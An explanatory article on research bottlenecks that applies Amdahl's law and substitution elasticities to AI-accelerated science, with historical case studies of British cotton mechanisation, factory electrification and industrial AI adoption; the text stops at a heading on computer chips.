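# Bottlenecks in Research: How Relieving One Constraint Exposes the Next

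## What a research bottleneck is and how to calculate the gain from removing it

A research bottleneck is the input or stage that currently limits the pace of a whole research effort, so that easing it helps more than easing any other. Research needs money, people's time, equipment and knowledge from earlier work, all at once. When one of these becomes more plentiful, progress speeds up until another limits it. After that, adding more of the plentiful input helps less and less. This has become a practical concern since AI systems took over much of the reading, coding and writing that researchers used to do themselves. How much faster science can go depends on how large a part of research that work was, and on whether doing more of it can make up for a shortage of anything else.

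### The chain of stages

Most projects pass through a similar chain. Someone chooses a question, proposes an answer, designs a test, runs it, analyses the results, checks that the conclusion holds, and puts it to use. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, give the example of a team that wants a drug molecule to bind to a malfunctioning protein. The team's idea narrows the search to a family of molecules, the design stage picks particular candidates, and the test measures in a laboratory whether they bind. (Real projects also run backwards: a scientist halfway through designing an experiment may see that the question was wrong and start again.)

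Most of the chain consists of cognitive labour, validation and adoption. Cognitive labour is thinking and writing, whether people or AI systems do it. Validation is finding out whether a proposed idea is true or works, by experiment, trial, proof checking or review. Adoption is the spread of a finished invention into use.

Even professional researchers spend only part of their working week on research. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey of 4,003 professors at large US research institutions. On average, the professors worked 48.6 hours a week, with 18.5 hours spent on research, 4.5 on raising money, 7.5 on administration, and the rest on teaching and other duties.

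### Which constraint binds

Economists call the bottleneck the binding constraint. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) give the term a precise meaning in *Growth Diagnostics*, a paper about poor countries with many problems and little political capacity to fix them. They assign each constraint a multiplier, which is the direct gain from easing that constraint slightly. A multiplier of zero means the constraint does not bind. They advise starting with the constraint that has the largest multiplier rather than the one that looks worst. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and gain almost nothing from lifting the tax, because nobody there has a project worth borrowing for. They also warn that easing one constraint can make another worse.

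Multipliers are hard to observe in science because hours and equipment often have no market price. Bertolotti and colleagues estimated them by asking professors how much salary they would give up for more of an input. The median professor would give up 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid one hour of administration. A freed hour is therefore worth about as much as $680 of additional funding, which suggests that time is a tighter constraint than money for the typical professor. However, the answers are hypothetical, and some of the $68 probably reflects a dislike of administrative work.

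### Stages that follow one another

When each stage has to wait for the one before, their times add up, and Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one of them. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, was arguing about machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. Engineers might halve that share, or do slightly better. Extra processors could then still never raise total speed more than five to seven times. The paper contains no equations, but the rule that now carries Amdahl's name is short:

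speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 50 spent on cognitive labour, 40 on experiments and 10 on review. If AI makes the cognitive labour ten times faster, that part takes 5 weeks and the whole project takes 55, a speed-up of about 1.8. If the cognitive labour took no time at all, the project would still take 50 weeks, a speed-up of 2. The tenfold improvement therefore saves 45 of the 50 weeks that faster cognitive labour could save.

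The bottleneck has moved from cognitive labour to experiments, which took 40% of the original project and take 73% of the shortened one. Halving the experiment time saves 20 weeks in both cases, which is 20% of the original project and 36% of the shortened one. Halving the cognitive labour would have been the best single step at the start, saving 25 weeks, but would now save only 2.5.

This calculation assumes that the other stages stay the same, so it may overstate the gain. *The Verification Bottleneck (2026)*, a study of peer review, cites a survey by Codreanu and colleagues in which 46% of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. If checking takes up a quarter of the 45 saved weeks, the project takes 66 weeks and the speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.5.

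Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a similar limit. People must still tell an AI system what they want, check its work and correct it. In the model, this effort grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as a fixed share of the decisions is new to the system. Better systems reduce the proportion but don't eliminate it. Liang acknowledges that this result follows from the model's assumptions, and that automatic checks, such as tests for code, weaken it. In the 100-week project, if people must still do 5 of the 50 weeks of cognitive labour, even infinitely fast AI can only cut the total to 55 weeks.

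The gain then depends only on p. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, asked 31 doctoral students in computer systems, the field that designs networks, databases and the like, how they spent their research time. Designing algorithms took 21.5% of it and evaluating them took 20.1%. The paper's AI method automates these two stages, so p is 41.6%, and by Amdahl's law making both instantaneous would speed up a project 1.7 times. That gain is modest, even though the method often matched or beat the best human designs within hours, at a cost of a few dollars to tens of dollars.

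For most fields there are only guesses. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that AI could address perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics and 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, which would limit the gain to 10 times in mathematics and 1.4 times in aviation. A moderate error in the aviation estimate would change its limit only slightly, but raising the mathematics estimate from 90% to 95% would double its limit to 20 times.

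### Stages that run side by side

When a laboratory or a whole field has many projects under way at once, the slowest step limits output, and speeding up any other step adds nothing. Suppose a laboratory can propose 50 candidate molecules a week, test 10 and check the results of 20. It finishes 10 a week. If AI lets it propose 500, it still finishes 10, and the backlog of untested candidates grows by 490 a week instead of 40. Doubling the testing capacity doubles the output to 20. Checking is then also at full capacity, so adding more testing capacity would not increase output further.

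In the 100-week project, speeding up any stage helped at least a little. Here the stage with the lowest capacity sets the output, so speeding up any other stage adds nothing. Both descriptions can be true of the same work. A doctoral student may finish a project in 55 weeks instead of 100, while the field makes no more discoveries than before because it has no more nights on the telescope.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, a paper on chip design, gives a condition for a checking stage to keep up: its load must stay below one. The load is the number of candidates arriving each week, times the share admitted to checking, times the average time per check in weeks, divided by the number of checkers. If AI agents produce 100 designs a week, a fifth go forward, and each check takes two days of a five-day week, ten checkers have a load of 0.8. If the agents double their output, the load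 rises to 1.6, and the queue grows for as long as output stays at that level.

Reviewers can also keep up by checking less carefully. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research (2026)*, if researchers produce k times as many manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays fixed, the checking each manuscript gets falls to roughly 1/k of its previous level. The bottleneck then causes no queue, but it lowers the standard of published work, which is much harder to notice than a delay.

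### How far one input can replace another

So far we have assumed that thinking cannot replace a missing experiment, but sometimes it can. Cheng and colleagues note that systems researchers often test an algorithm in a simulator, which can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, and three averages illustrate its effect. Suppose two inputs, thinking and experiments, both start at 1, and thinking grows while experiments stay fixed. The arithmetic average is half the sum of the two, the geometric average is the square root of their product, and the harmonic average is 2 divided by the sum of 1/thinking and 1/experiments.

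| How the inputs combine | Elasticity of substitution | Output when thinking is 10 | Output when thinking is 100 | Output when thinking grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | Infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | No ceiling |
| Geometric average | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| Harmonic average | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| The smaller of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The harmonic row matches the 100-week project, with 1.8 for a tenfold improvement and a ceiling of 2, because Amdahl's law is a harmonic average, as Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. The bottom row is the laboratory with its stages side by side. When the elasticity is below one, the gain from making one input abundant has a ceiling set by the other input, while at one or above there is no ceiling.

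The gain therefore depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which economists can measure only roughly. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields that place the typical field near the harmonic row, but these come from differences between people on research teams, and machines may behave differently. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* estimates the elasticity between computing power and researchers at either 2.58 or about zero, depending on how one defines the computing input.

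### The idea production function

Economists who study long-run growth usually leave out the stages and write research as a single equation, the idea production function. Agrawal and colleagues use its simplest form:

new ideas per year = research productivity × existing ideas × number of scientists

Existing ideas appear on the right side because researchers build on what they know. Dividing both sides by existing ideas turns the left side into a growth rate, so research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of scientists. If a field doubles its scientists and its knowledge keeps growing at 2% a year, research productivity has halved.

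Agrawal and colleagues then treat research productivity as the product of four factors, one each for questions, ideas, designs and tests. Doubling any one factor doubles the output. This doesn't contradict Amdahl's law, because the factors mostly measure how well a stage succeeds, while Amdahl's law deals only with how long it takes. The factor for questions, for instance, is a probability, so it cannot rise above one.

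The difference matters for cheap cognitive labour, because better thinking can produce more discoveries from the same number of experiments. If one in ten of the molecules a laboratory tests binds, and better predictions raise that to two in ten, the laboratory makes twice as many discoveries with the same benches and staff. An estimate that counts only the hours of desk work AI saves leaves out this gain.

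### What the simple picture leaves out

People usually expand a project once part of it becomes faster. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports on three physics programs run on 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, so Amdahl's law predicted speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The measured speed-ups were between 1,016 and 1,021. Users with a more powerful machine had asked for finer grids and more time steps, and nearly all of that additional work could run in parallel.

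A research team can do the same. If it still spends 50 weeks thinking but thinks ten times faster, in 100 weeks it does work that would previously have taken 550. That is 5.5 times as much, as shown in the arithmetic row of the table. It is doubtful that this means 5.5 times as much science where each new hypothesis needs its own experiment, because the team would have to run more experiments too. Liang thinks Gustafson's argument holds for doing more routine work but not for exploring new ground.

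Teams also rearrange the stages of a project. Wang notes that overlapping two stages can shorten a project even when nobody does less work, and that a faster first stage may save no time if its output just waits longer for a review slot. In Jones's model, a laboratory with a fixed budget also shifts its spending toward people as machines get better at the tasks they already do, because those tasks need less of the money.

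Inventors also have the most to gain from easing a bottleneck. A survey by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) found that researchers use AI more for the tasks that take up most of their time. Amdahl acknowledged in 1967 that computer engineers had overcome each earlier obstacle in turn, but he wrote of these obstacles that "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks". The maximum speedup of 2 in the 100-week project applies only until someone finds a way to run the experiments in less than 40 weeks.

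## Cotton textiles, 1733 to the 1830s: weaving, spinning and raw cotton

The British cotton industry is the standard historical example of a bottleneck that moved from one stage to the next. In the usual account, the flying shuttle sped up weaving and caused a shortage of yarn. Spinning machines then produced more yarn than weavers could use, until the power loom sped up weaving again. Historians now doubt that the flying shuttle caused the yarn shortage, but the evidence that the power loom relieved the later bottleneck in weaving is fairly good.

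To make cotton cloth, workers cleaned the raw cotton, straightened its fibres with wire-toothed brushes (carding), drew them into a loose rope called a roving, and spun the roving into yarn. A weaver then stretched one set of yarns, the warp, along the loom and passed another, the weft, across it. The warp had to be strong, so before the 1770s Lancashire weavers mostly used imported linen for it and cotton for the weft.

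### The flying shuttle and the spinning jenny

The shuttle carries the weft across the loom. Weavers used to throw it by hand, so a wide cloth needed two people. In 1733 John Kay patented a shuttle that ran along a track when the weaver jerked a cord, which let one person weave wide cloth, and do it faster. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, opponents of the shuttle drove Kay out of Colchester in 1738.

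James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built the spinning jenny about thirty years later, between 1764 and 1767. Few of the county's cotton weavers used the flying shuttle by then, and it would not have helped them much, because most cotton cloth was less than a yard and a quarter wide. O'Brien (2019) concludes in *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry* that the shuttle spread too slowly and affected the demand for yarn too little to explain the spinning machines.

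Hargreaves did face a shortage of spinners, but it was local and had a different cause. Weavers around Blackburn made a plain half-linen, half-cotton cloth for printing. From about 1750 their employers gave them raw cotton and left them to get it spun. Meanwhile the makers of worsted, a woollen cloth, were expanding into the same villages and offering women attractive wages. The jenny let a weaver's own children do the spinning, because a wooden clasp replaced the spinner's trained fingers. One person could spin eight threads at once on the first machine and sixteen on the version Hargreaves patented in 1770. By the early 1780s some jennies had eighty spindles or more.

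When raw cotton prices rose in the 1740s, makers of striped and checked cloth used more linen. Makers of printed cloth couldn't do this, because linen takes dye poorly and the pattern would have come out speckled. Linen was therefore a poor substitute for cotton in the branch of the industry where Hargreaves worked. That fits the idea that bottlenecks prompt inventions, although worsted and sailcloth makers came under similar pressure in the same decades and invented nothing comparable.

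### From too little yarn to too much

The jenny's yarn was soft and suitable only for weft. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew the fibres out between rollers and twisted them continuously, which made a yarn strong enough for warp. British manufacturers could now sell cloth with cotton in both warp and weft. The historian John Styles describes a customer who still had no name for this cloth three years after it appeared and asked for a print that was "Cotten both ways". Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined Arkwright's rollers with the jenny's stretching motion and could spin fine yarn.

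The journalist Edward Baines looked back on these machines in 1835, in a passage reprinted as *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning* (2017). Baines thought that slow and expensive hand spinning had been a great obstacle to the industry, and wrote that one pair of hands could now spin up to a thousand threads. Harold Catling's book *The Spinning Mule* (1970) gives estimates of the labour saved:

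| Method of spinning | Approximate date | Operative hours per 100 pounds of cotton |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, in India | 18th century | More than 50,000 |
| Crompton's mule | 1780 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles | 1790 | 1,000 |
| Mule with partial power drive | 1795 | 300 |
| Richard Roberts's automatic mule | 1825 | 135 |

The first step in the table overstates the gain for Lancashire, where hand spinners made much coarser yarn that took far less time to spin. The fifteenfold fall between 1780 and 1825 is a better guide because it compares one mule with another.

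Faster spinning soon created a bottleneck in carding and roving, the steps that prepare cotton for spinning, which the jenny did not speed up. These steps had made up 33% of the cost of hand-spun yarn in Lancashire in 1755. In a French workshop with thirty-spindle jennies, they made up 43% of the cost in 1779. Employment shifted even more. Lancashire hand spinning used one preparatory worker for every three spinners, while a Barcelona workshop with jennies in 1786 used five for every four. Manufacturers then brought in carding machines and large jennies for making rovings. Amdahl's law would predict this sequence, which is better documented than any effect of the flying shuttle.

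### The boom in hand weaving and the power loom

By the late 1780s factories were turning out cheap yarn, and people still had to weave it by hand. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, puts together the following counts for Britain:

| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Hand-loom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 0% | None | 37,000 |
| 1792 | 0% | None in regular use | 95,000 |
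| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |

For forty years the industry dealt with its weaving bottleneck mainly by hiring more weavers, and it had to pay them well. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned 93% more than they would have if the ratio of their pay to a building labourer's wage had stayed at its 1770s level.

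Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little about machinery, thought of a mechanical loom in 1784 after talking to some Manchester gentlemen on holiday. He spent about £30,000 but never produced a profitable loom. William Horrocks of Stockport produced one, using a design patented in 1802. His loom averaged 35 passes of the shuttle per minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65 over the working day. But a factory could run the loom for 12 to 14 hours a day and pay the women who tended it less than hand weavers earned. In 1803 Thomas Johnson invented a machine that stiffened the warp before weaving, which allowed one worker to tend two looms.

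Allen uses a cost model of a 100-loom mill to estimate how fast a power loom had to run to compete. At the average prices of 1800 to 1817, a piece of printing cloth sold for 300 pence, and a power loom with Johnson's machine broke even at 33 passes per minute. If hand weavers had still earned only 70% of a labourer's wage, as they did around 1770, the cloth would have sold for 245 pence and the loom would have needed about 70 passes per minute to break even. Looms did not reach that speed until just before 1822. By this estimate, the weavers' high pay made the power loom viable almost twenty years earlier.

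Horrocks achieved 35, close enough to 33 to support the model. Even so, manufacturers bought few power looms when hand weavers' pay was highest, and most of the growth came after 1820, as that pay collapsed. High wages seem to have kept a barely competitive machine in use long enough for engineers to improve it. Richard Roberts's loom of 1822 averaged 76 passes per minute, and looms reached about 100 by 1836 and 200 by 1860.

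The same power looms could weave Irish linen with small changes, and manufacturers in Ulster knew about them, yet in the 1840s they still employed hand weavers at about a shilling a day. Wages rose after the Famine, and power weaving spread quickly in the 1850s.

### Raw cotton, the gin and slavery

The new mills needed far more raw cotton. British imports grew from about 5 million pounds a year in the early 1770s to 56 million in 1800 and more than 260 million in 1830. Enslaved people grew much of this cotton from the start. In the mid-1760s Lancashire already got 82% of its cotton from the New World, chiefly from Britain's Caribbean colonies.

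The American South had plenty of land for short-fibred cotton, whose seeds cling to the fibre, but a person could clean only about a pound a day by hand. Eli Whitney's gin, patented in 1794, used wire teeth on a turning cylinder to pull the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds. With it, one worker could clean about fifty pounds a day. American cotton output rose from around 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to roughly 2 billion in 1860.

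Once cleaning was cheap, land and the labour of planting, weeding and picking limited output. The gin had saved labour in cleaning but greatly increased the demand for it in the fields. Planters took that labour by force. Over the same seventy years, slaveholders and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the older states to the cotton lands further south and west, splitting up many families. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million. British demand and the federal government's removal of Native Americans from the land also drove this expansion, but without a cheap way to clean short-fibred cotton, planters would have had much less use for more land and more enslaved people.

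### Why inventors worked on these problems

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, asks why inventors attack one problem and ignore a hundred others. The profit motive cannot explain the choice, because a firm gains from cutting any cost. He argues that certain events act as focusing devices, which direct skilled people's attention to a particular problem. One such event is an imbalance between connected parts. For example, when toolmakers introduced high-speed steel around 1900, it could cut metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute instead of about 20, but existing lathes could not take the strain. Engineers had to redesign nearly the whole machine to use the new steel properly, and along the way they invented better gears than the steel required.

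Strikes could have the same effect. Roberts built the automatic mule in 1825 because Manchester manufacturers, facing a strike by their highly skilled spinners, asked him for one. Rosenberg thinks the fear of such strikes drove the search for labour-saving machines perhaps even more than wage levels did.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, described a similar idea using the military term "reverse salient", a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. In a passage quoted on the blog Rough Type, he applies the term to components of a technological system that "fall behind or out of line" and hold back the growth of the whole. Edison's direct-current stations, for instance, could serve only nearby customers because sending low-voltage power any distance took too much copper. Other engineers avoided the problem with a rival system, alternating current.

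Hughes's systems also include more than machines. Hughes (1991) argues in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that engineers must master social, political and economic factors as well as technical ones. The lagging part may therefore be an organisation or a law, as when factory layouts later delayed the gains from electric motors.

O'Brien criticizes explanations of this kind, which historians call challenge and response, because almost any series of inventions fits them in hindsight and they don't explain why one response takes five years and another fifty. If they were right, patents should also cluster at the stages where there were shortages. Cotton patents don't, and the clusters that do appear in textile patents are around improvements to existing machines. Rosenberg had conceded that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing", which is close to O'Brien's first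 objection.

The rival explanations have gaps too. Allen argues more generally that Britain mechanised first because its labour was expensive and its coal was cheap. O'Brien accepts that coal was important but points out that the wage comparisons rest mostly on men in the building trades, and that there are hardly any records of what Lancashire women earned from spinning cotton. Coal can't have mattered much for the early power loom, at least directly, since in Allen's figures it cost 3.3 pence for a piece of cloth that sold for 300 pence.

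The jenny's poor reception in France is also ambiguous. World History Encyclopedia suggests that French wages were too low to justify the machine. French inspectors and manufacturers at the time said that the jenny was unprofitable with the short, coarse cotton that most French spinners used. Of forty jennies handed out at Noyon for making coarse cloth, only six were still in use in 1789.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr puts more weight on useful knowledge, meaning the growing exchange between people who studied nature and people who made things. Cartwright partly fits this account. He admired Newton, got the idea for the loom from French mechanical figures, and had to hire a smith and a carpenter to build it. Hargreaves, who may have been illiterate, fits it poorly. Mokyr's account may help explain why Britain had so many people who could build and repair such machines, but it does little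 to explain why a particular machine appeared when it did.

Challenge and response therefore holds up best for weaving, where figures exist for each step from cheap yarn to higher pay to a lower threshold for the power loom. It holds up in a narrower form for the jenny, and poorly for the flying shuttle. Even in weaving, the prospect of a reward did not produce a solution quickly. Cartwright had a patent by 1785, but the first profitable power loom came about 18 years later, and power looms did not weave most of Britain's cotton cloth until around 1830. The reward also did not reliably go to the people who did the work. Cartwright got £10,000 from Parliament in 1809, a third of what the loom had cost.

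Picking cotton took far longer to mechanise. It was a bottleneck for American growers throughout the nineteenth century, and commercially viable picking machines arrived only in the 1940s. Rosenberg suggests that farming problems took so long to solve partly because the farmers who noticed them usually lacked the training to fix them, whereas factories had mechanics on the spot.

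## Electric motors in factories: why adoption took decades

American manufacturers first ran machines with electric motors in 1883, but productivity in their factories did not rise sharply until the 1920s. At first they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. The larger gains came when they redesigned machines, buildings and the order of work around electric motors. Economists often use this history to show that slow adoption can hold back progress long after an invention is ready.

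### How a steam-driven factory worked

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long iron or steel rods called line shafts, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and the shorter shafts to the machines. Other belts passed through holes in the ceiling to drive the line shafts on the floors above.

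Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned from morning to night even if few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

### From one motor to hundreds

At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept all the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Replacing the engine suited small workshops, because a small steam engine burned about five times as much coal as a large one for the same work. Large factories had less reason to switch.

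In the 1890s some manufacturers began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors this way and could shut down one department while the others kept working. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very hard to power with belts from a central engine.

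In the last step, manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order of the work and run cranes where the belts had been. They could also build lighter, single-storey plants, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Unit drive became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

Devine (1982), in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives figures for the whole period:

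| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose 12% between 1909 and 1919, while electric motors went from supplying a quarter of factory power to more than half. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose 72%, and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by about half.

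In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker, summarising manufacturers' reports, said that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so they probably overstate the typical gain. Cheaper power cannot explain a gain of this size. Devine estimates that driving the machinery made up less than a tenth of total production cost, probably closer to a twentieth. By the reasoning of Amdahl's law, even free power would have cut costs by no more than 5 to 10%. Manufacturers had also stopped caring much about power bills. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said the company's motors would have been worth installing even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

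### What held manufacturers back

Electricity was hard to get at first, because Edison's direct-current stations had a short range and large amounts of current were expensive or unavailable. Utilities increasingly supplied alternating current after the Niagara Falls station opened in 1895. Even so, factories in 1909 generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 utilities supplied 57%. Utilities had switched to steam turbines, which were cheaper per unit of power the larger they were, and had merged small local systems to find enough customers for large turbines.

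The real price of electric power also fell slowly at first, by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). It then fell by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, which left it about four fifths lower in 1920 than in 1902.

Direct-current motors could run at different speeds, but they threw sparks and needed regular attention. The alternating-current motor, on sale from 1892, was smaller, simpler and cheaper, but it ran well at only one speed. Engineers looked for a way to vary its speed, but the problem mostly went away because factories were moving to specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds. Devine is unsure whether the motors caused this specialisation or merely benefited from it. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines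 they had always built for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted just 30% of their products for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

Existing factories also slowed adoption. An owner who had already paid for a working steam plant compared only its running costs with the full price of a new plant. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, think this was the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. Owners could add motors to an old building, but the machines would still be on several floors and in the wrong order. High investment in the 1920s gave many firms the chance to build new factories. Some never did, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

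Engineers and managers also had to learn how best to use the motor. In the early 1890s most saw electricity as a way to bring power to a factory from a distant river or coal depot. The engineer H. C. Spaulding argued in 1891 that it should also distribute power inside the building, and technical societies then debated group and unit drive for years. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer thought it difficult to choose between them without knowing all the operating conditions. Some utilities tried to speed adoption. From 1905, for example, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering work for free.

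It is hard to say how much of the delay each obstacle caused, because several eased together between 1914 and 1920. The price of electricity probably mattered most before then. After 1920 electricity was cheap and the motors were good, so the remaining constraints were old buildings and the work of reorganising them.

### David's argument and its critics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, thought it was too early to be disappointed in computers and replied with a 1990 paper called "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* summarises his argument that although generating stations had opened in New York and London by 1881, an observer in 1900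 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

Part of the argument is arithmetic. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and they spread fastest when about half of firms have adopted them. Each new adopter saves the same amount, but total costs fall as adoption spreads, so each saving is a larger fraction of the total. The effect on productivity growth therefore peaks somewhat after the halfway point, which American factories passed around 1919.

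Jack Triplett, another economist, objected that computers were getting cheaper far faster than electricity had, so there was no reason to expect the same long wait. David answered with an estimate by Daniel Sichel that the price of computer services fell 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, compared with 7.0% for electricity from 1899 to 1948. This comparison is not very convincing, since the price of electricity was falling by only 1.3% a year at a similarly early stage. David also replied, more convincingly, that the price of the new input doesn't determine the pace of adoption if firms must first change everything around it.

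Sichel had a simpler explanation for the missing gains. Computers and software were still such a small part of the economy's capital that they could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. David accepted that this might be true, but pointed out that it did not explain why productivity growth had fallen so far since the 1960s.

Electrification only partly explains the productivity growth of the 1920s, as David later acknowledged. David and Wright calculate that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but electrification was not the only possible one. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70%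 higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading in the same years.

David and Wright still give electricity a large role, because output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most. A more direct test would compare factories with and without unit drive, but nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used. As a rough substitute, David used the growth of "secondary motors", his term for those that drove tools and machinery on the factory floor.

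Later technologies have not clearly spread faster than earlier ones. In David's figures, electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory power, while computers took 18 years to make the same climb as a share of the services that businesses get from their equipment. Only the computer figures count improvements in quality, so the true difference may be smaller. Electric motors also spread more slowly than the older power loom. Motors took 30 years to go from under 1% of factory power to 53%, while power looms took 20 years to go from 1% to 55% of British cotton cloth.

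### The productivity J-curve

National statistics count a factory's purchase of a machine as investment, but mostly leave out the work of reorganising the factory. If staff spend a year working out a new layout and learning to use it, statisticians record their wages but no investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed that this makes measured productivity too low at first and too high later, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve after its shape on a graph.

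Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year, or $100,000 each. For two years, 10 of them stop making goods and redesign the plant. Sales fall to $9 million a year, so measured output per worker falls by 10%. But the 10 workers have also produced a better way of running the factory, which cost $1 million a year to develop. If statisticians counted that $1 million as output, total output would still be $10 million a year and productivity would not have changed.

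In the third year all 100 workers return to production and the new layout lifts sales to $11 million, so measured productivity is 10% above where it started. This overstates the improvement, because the firm is also using $2 million of capital that the statistics don't include. If that capital needs to earn $400,000 a year to cover its wear and a normal profit, only $600,000 of the extra $1 million is a gain in efficiency, and the true improvement is 6%.

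The early loss in this example comes only from the accounting. If moving the machines also stopped production for a month, the firm would permanently lose those sales as well, and that loss would remain even with better statistics.

The slow growth before 1919 and the surge after it look like a J-curve, but the figures are not enough to confirm one. Output per unit of capital had already fallen from 100 to 70 by 1899, when motors supplied only 5% of factory power, so electrification cannot have caused most of that decline.

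### AI in American factories

The evidence is better for AI. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that 22.8% of US manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used it lightly. Non-users most often cited cost or the lack of a suitable use, followed by a shortage of expertise. Plants that were already more productive were no more likely to adopt it.

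Manufacturers that adopted AI often lost productivity at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 with records from tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A second method, meant to isolate the causal effect, put the loss at about 44%. That estimate applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the necessary skills, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical.

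Much of the loss seems to have been real. Plants that used AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that they were rearranging production. Recovery depended heavily on a plant's age. Among younger plants, the same increase in AI use went with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021, although this counts only plants that survived. Older plants suffered most of the losses. About half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well, so their routines partly held them back, whereas the steam factories had been held back by their buildings.

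These results are weak evidence about today's AI systems. The performance data end in 2022, before most firms had tried large language models, when typical uses of AI included spotting defects in photographs of products. A firm can also start using a language model without constructing a new building, which caused one of the longest delays in electrification. It must still decide which jobs to reorganise and who will check the results. Even when one firm succeeds, others may be slow to copy it. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* lists the slowing spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest as a possible reason for weak growth.

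Measuring one plant at a time may also miss some of the benefit. In companies that used AI at only some sites, McElheran and colleagues estimate that labour productivity was 40% higher at the sites that did not use it. The estimate relies on the same method as the 44% loss, so its size is doubtful, but it suggests that one plant can lose productivity while its staff learn to use AI and other plants in the company gain.

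## Computer chips: whether ideas are getting harder to find

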